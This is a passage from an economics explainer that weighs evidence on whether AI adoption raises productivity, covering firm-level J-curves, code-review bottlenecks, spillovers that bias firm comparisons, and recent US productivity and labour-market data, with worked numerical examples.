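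Their results suggest that the losses came at least partly from disruption to production, not just from accounting. Factories using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs in the short term. At older plants, about half of the fall was associated with managers abandoning structured practices, similar to Toyota's "lean" production, that had previously worked.

Growth came later, from 2017 to 2021, when AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 percent higher labour productivity growth at younger plants and 0.8 percent employment growth at firms of all ages. Manufacturing as a whole shrank by 1.5 percent over the same period.

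Those gains apply only to businesses that survived, and closures alone can produce a J-curve in the average. Suppose AI permanently lowers productivity by 10 percent at five plants and raises it by 5 percent at five others. The average effect is −2.5 percent. If the five losers close, the average among the rest becomes +5 percent, although AI's effect on each plant hasn't changed. The researchers also don't know the year in which each plant adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, co-wrote the study with three others.

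The dip could be shallower for generative AI, because a chatbot subscription doesn't require new machinery. But a software company that changes who may approve code is still changing how it produces software, and that could take as long as rearranging a factory.

### Telling a delay from a limit

If firms are merely slow to adapt, finished work should rise the longer they have had AI, even if the tools stay the same, and review times should eventually come back down. If human review permanently limits output, each further increase in code should add less, and output should rise only when firms add reviewers or make reviewing faster. Early on, the two cases can look identical. These figures are invented:

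| Effect on finished work | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −2% | +4% | +15% |
| Permanent limit | +2% | +4% | +4% |

A study with a margin of error of 8 points would find no significant effect in either case after one or two years. The August estimates for agents cover about that much time or less, because agents came into wide use only in 2025 and the data end in March 2026.

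In the November revision, Woodruff reports that finished tasks rise by 13.7 percent after firms adopt agents, a result of borderline significance. That is above the 12 percent that the August version had ruled out. But the effect on lines of code also grew, from 30 to 44 percent. Finished work therefore rose by about 31 percent as much as code did (13.7 ÷ 44), which is within the 40 percent that the August estimates allowed for (12 ÷ 30). Firms may be finishing much the same share of a larger amount of code, rather than catching up after a delay. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each took nearly 60 percent longer than before agents. The sample also changed between the two versions, from 718 firms to 655.

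A limit of this kind lasts only while review stays as it is. In a five-year simulation in Woodruff's revised paper, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap between them suggests how much output depends on whether AI can both write and check code.

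Comparing firms in the same month could help separate the effect of experience from that of better tools. In August 2026, a firm that had used agents for 18 months and one that had used them for six could buy the same products, so a larger gain at the first would suggest that gains take time to appear. But the first firm might also be better managed. Contract dates set before agents went on sale would address this problem because they lead some firms to adopt earlier for reasons unrelated to management. Raymond and Dillon propose using such dates to study later AI tools, but their own estimates reach only about a year past the review, which is too soon to see the end of a J-curve.

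## Do gains at adopting firms add up to growth in the economy?

Firms that use AI can grow without the economy growing, if they take their extra sales from competitors. The economy can also gain more than the adopters do, if their customers and rivals benefit too. Comparisons between firms can't separate these cases, so economists also look for AI's effects in national statistics. American productivity has grown faster in recent years than it did in the 2010s, but Federal Reserve economists think the causes probably predate generative AI.

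### Sales taken from other firms

Take two equal groups of firms, each with sales of 100. One group adopts AI and uses it to win 10 in sales from the other. Adopters now sell 110 and the others 90, so a difference-in-differences study finds

(110 − 100) − (90 − 100) = 20

Adopters' sales rose by 10 and the other firms' sales fell by 10, so total sales are still 200. The study overstates the adopters' gain as 20 because it assumes they would also have lost 10 without AI. A recession could have caused the same fall in the other firms' sales, and we can't tell from the sales figures alone whether they lost those sales to a recession or to the adopters.

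Economists call an effect on firms that didn't adopt a spillover. It can also be positive. Suppose adopters lower their prices, and the other firms, which buy from them, can then sell more themselves. The estimate is now too small:

| What AI does | Adopters' sales | Other firms' sales | Estimated effect | Change in total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves sales to adopters | +10 | −10 | +20 | 0 |
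| Helps adopters most, others somewhat | +10 | +6 | +4 | +16 |
| Helps every firm equally | +8 | +8 | 0 | +16 |

The estimate is adopters' gain in sales minus other firms' gain, whereas the change in total sales is the sum of the two. The estimate can therefore be large when total sales haven't grown, if other firms lost what adopters gained. It can also be zero when total sales have grown a lot, if both groups gained equally.

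When few firms adopt, the estimated gain is about right for the adopters but can still be wrong for the economy. If 10 firms out of 100 each take 10 in sales from the other 90, those 90 lose only about 1.1 each. Comparing the two groups gives a gain of 11.1, close to the adopters' true gain of 10, but total sales haven't changed. Even a real change at a small group of firms may barely affect the total. The Danish firms that fell behind their earlier employment path, for example, were too small a group to change total employment.

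Researchers can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by comparing whole markets. Barwick and colleagues did this and found that AI had enlarged some product categories on a Chinese shopping platform.

The economy can still become more productive when adopters grow by taking customers from rivals. Suppose adopters and non-adopters each start with 100 workers and sell 100 units, and AI then lets adopters make each unit with 10 percent less labour. If adopters take 10 units of sales from non-adopters, they sell 110 units with 99 workers, while non-adopters sell 90 with 90. Total sales are still 200 units, but they now take 189 workers, so output per worker is 5.8 percent higher. Whether the economy grows depends on whether the other 11 workers find productive work elsewhere.

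### Effects that reach every firm

The last row of the table is the hardest case for studies of firms. Write *c* for a gain that AI brings to every firm and *d* for the extra gain at adopters. The comparison gives

(c + d) − c = d

and *c* disappears, however large it is. More data on the same firms wouldn't bring it back.

Lower prices can affect adopters and non-adopters equally, so comparing the two groups misses the effect. If coding agents make software cheap to write, Larch, the invented software company, may have to cut its prices whether or not it uses them, because its customers can go elsewhere. Those customers benefit, but the comparison doesn't capture their gain. Higher demand can also affect both groups, for example if workers on data centre projects spend their wages at firms of every kind. Startups founded after ChatGPT's release cause a related problem because they have no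 earlier sales to compare, even if they take customers from both groups.

To estimate *c*, an economist would need a similar economy without AI, but none exists because most rich countries got access to ChatGPT at the same time.

### How large should the national effect be?

A rough calculation gives an idea of what to look for:

national gain = adopters' share of the economy × average gain at adopters + spillovers

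Firms using AI of any kind accounted for 32 percent of American jobs at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau. If each had become 4 percent more productive, as Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for European adopters, and there were no spillovers, national productivity would be about 1.3 percent higher (0.32 × 4). Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.4 percentage points a year. The American executives' estimate of their own firms' gain, 0.24 percent over three years, works out to less than 0.1 points a year.

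Other estimates that Imas has collected vary as much. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution to total factor productivity growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points. The St. Louis Fed calculated that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared, but it relied on workers' own reports of time saved, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Workers who do save time may also rest instead of producing more.

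An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point would be valuable if it lasted for decades, but it is small compared with the usual fluctuations in national productivity.

### Does AI already show in American productivity?

Two economists argued in early 2026 that gains at adopting firms do add up to growth in the economy. Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times in February that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. The government had just lowered its count of new jobs by about 403,000 while output seemed to be growing strongly, which implied that each worker was producing more. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had been sceptical but agreed in March. He put productivity growth at 2.8 percent over the latest year and 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, a better run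 than any since 1973 except the dotcom boom. Imas, who reports both arguments, was persuaded to revise his own view.

*Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy.

Part of Brynjolfsson's evidence has since weakened. He cited annualized GDP growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure is now 0.2 percent, according to a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The difference is about 0.9 percent of output by the end of that year, more than twice the 0.4 points a year in the rough calculation. The correction to productivity may be smaller, because GDP includes government and the productivity figures do not.

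Growth also looks less exceptional in the latest data. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was no faster than the average since 2019, although coding agents were in wide use that year. Growth in the third quarter itself was stronger, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent by the first estimate (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The government later raised its figure for GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the productivity estimate will probably rise too, but a revision of that size would add only 0.2 or 0.3 points to growth over the year.

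Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the pickup. Furman puts average productivity growth at 2.2 percent a year over six years and 2.5 percent over the last two. That implies growth of about 2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2023, when few firms used generative AI. AI could explain at most the extra half a percentage point since then, unless the earlier causes had faded and AI took their place.

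Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The four Federal Reserve economists judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and its effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely later. The review came out in November 2026, but most of the analysis was complete by June, so it contains little on the agents and models released since then.

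Changes in who is working can also raise average productivity. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, points to a sharp fall in temporary employment and to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from lower-productivity industries such as farming and construction. Suppose 90 workers each produce $110,000 a year and 10 each produce $50,000. If two of the less productive workers leave, output per worker rises by about 1 percent, although nobody has become more productive and total output has fallen by about 1 percent.

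Economists may not be able to settle the question for some time. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that they recognised the productivity surge of the 1990s only once it was well under way.

### Have the industries that use AI sped up most?

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have improved most in the industries that use it most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, tested this using the Census Bureau's adoption rates, which cover all kinds of AI. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, industries with adoption rates 10 percentage points higher typically had annual productivity growth about 2 percentage points higher. Adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

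That relationship is too steep to be the effect of AI on adopters alone. If each adopting firm gains 4 percent, 10 more adopters in every 100 firms should raise an industry's productivity by about 0.4 percent in total, but the relationship implies a difference of 3 percent over just a year and a half. Either spillovers within industries are very large or, more plausibly, industries such as information were growing faster for other reasons.

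Comparing each industry with its own past removes some of those other reasons. Çakır Melek and Miller calculated how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. That contribution depends on the industry's size as well as its own growth. Adoption accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in these changes. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than the information sector's, even though manufacturers reported less AI use. The overall pickup was also narrow, with industries producing nearly two thirds of the economy's output making no net contribution to productivity growth after mid-2022. A narrow pickup would be expected early in the spread of a new technology, but it could also result from good luck in a few industries.

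*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorted industries by their exposure to AI instead of their use of it. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries such as finance and information, but the trends have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be better evidence of an AI effect. Comparing industries would still miss gains common to all of them, just as comparing firms misses gains common to all firms. Statisticians also often infer the output of services from revenue, so a law firm that uses AI to cut its fees may appear to have produced less.

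Some industry evidence is more favourable. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI was associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The result was less robust when they assumed a different date for AI becoming pervasive. In their main model, AI was also associated with a shift towards younger workers, the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records.

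The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that this sector's productivity growth since the arrival of generative AI has been well above both its own earlier pace and the national rate. The other comparisons mostly show no such acceleration. But the sector includes many of the companies that sell software and computing power, so its growth may come from building AI rather than using it.

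### Building AI and using it

Spending on AI raises GDP before anyone uses the AI. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $60 million of imported chips. GDP includes investment but excludes imports, so it rises by $40 million that year, even if the data centre stands idle. The gain from using AI comes later, if firms produce more with the computing power.

Soto and colleagues estimate the contribution of this kind of spending by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment and adjusting for trade. These categories also include ordinary office computers and software. By this measure, the spending raised American growth noticeably between the start of 2025 and early 2026, but the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter because surges in imports offset much of the investment. Brown lists investment in AI and software, along with consumer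 spending, among the reasons for the large upward revision to growth in the third quarter of 2026.

For a similar reason, AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to the gains from using AI. When Larch buys coding agents, its value added falls by as much as the seller's revenue rises. GDP rises only when Larch produces more with the agents or with the people they free up.

Çakır Melek and Miller's figures suggest that firms supplying technology account for much of the productivity growth in the industry data. Within the information sector, contributions to growth shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing, hosting and publishing, which includes software publishers. In professional services, computer systems design was among the largest contributors. These industries use AI heavily, but they also sell computing and software to other industries.

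The data-centre building boom can bias comparisons between firms in both directions. A company that makes software for data centres probably uses AI itself, so a study would wrongly credit its boom in orders to adoption. An electrical contractor with the same boom in orders may not use AI, in which case it would raise growth in the comparison group and make adoption look less useful. The boom also raises costs for other firms, including those that don't use AI, such as a bakery that has to pay more for its computers. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have risen for memory chips and other things data centres need, and for software, by enough to push up overall inflation.

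### What national employment data can detect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether AI has changed the American labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

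For its 2025 report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab tracked how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release and what share of workers had jobs with high, medium or low exposure to generative AI. The share in highly exposed jobs stayed steady, though it should have fallen if AI were replacing people on a large scale.

This approach is good at detecting widespread job losses. Suppose 30 percent of workers have highly exposed jobs and a tenth of those jobs disappear. The share of workers in such jobs falls to 27.8 percent, which would be hard to miss. Now suppose the losses are confined to 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs, who make up 2 percent of all workers. If their number falls by 16 percent, the relative decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in the November 2025 version of their study, the share falls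 only to 29.8 percent, a change that ordinary shifts in the economy could easily hide. The Yale result and the payroll evidence can therefore both be right.

The method also can't show whether AI has made firms grow. If every firm produced 5 percent more with the same staff, the mix of occupations would not change.

Estimates of AI's effect on new graduates depend on which graduates are studied. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the fields most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. If those fields produce a quarter of all graduates,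 a 5-point fall there lowers employment among all graduates by only 1.25 points, which a household survey could miss. Earnings were lower partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors, and unemployment figures count them as employed.
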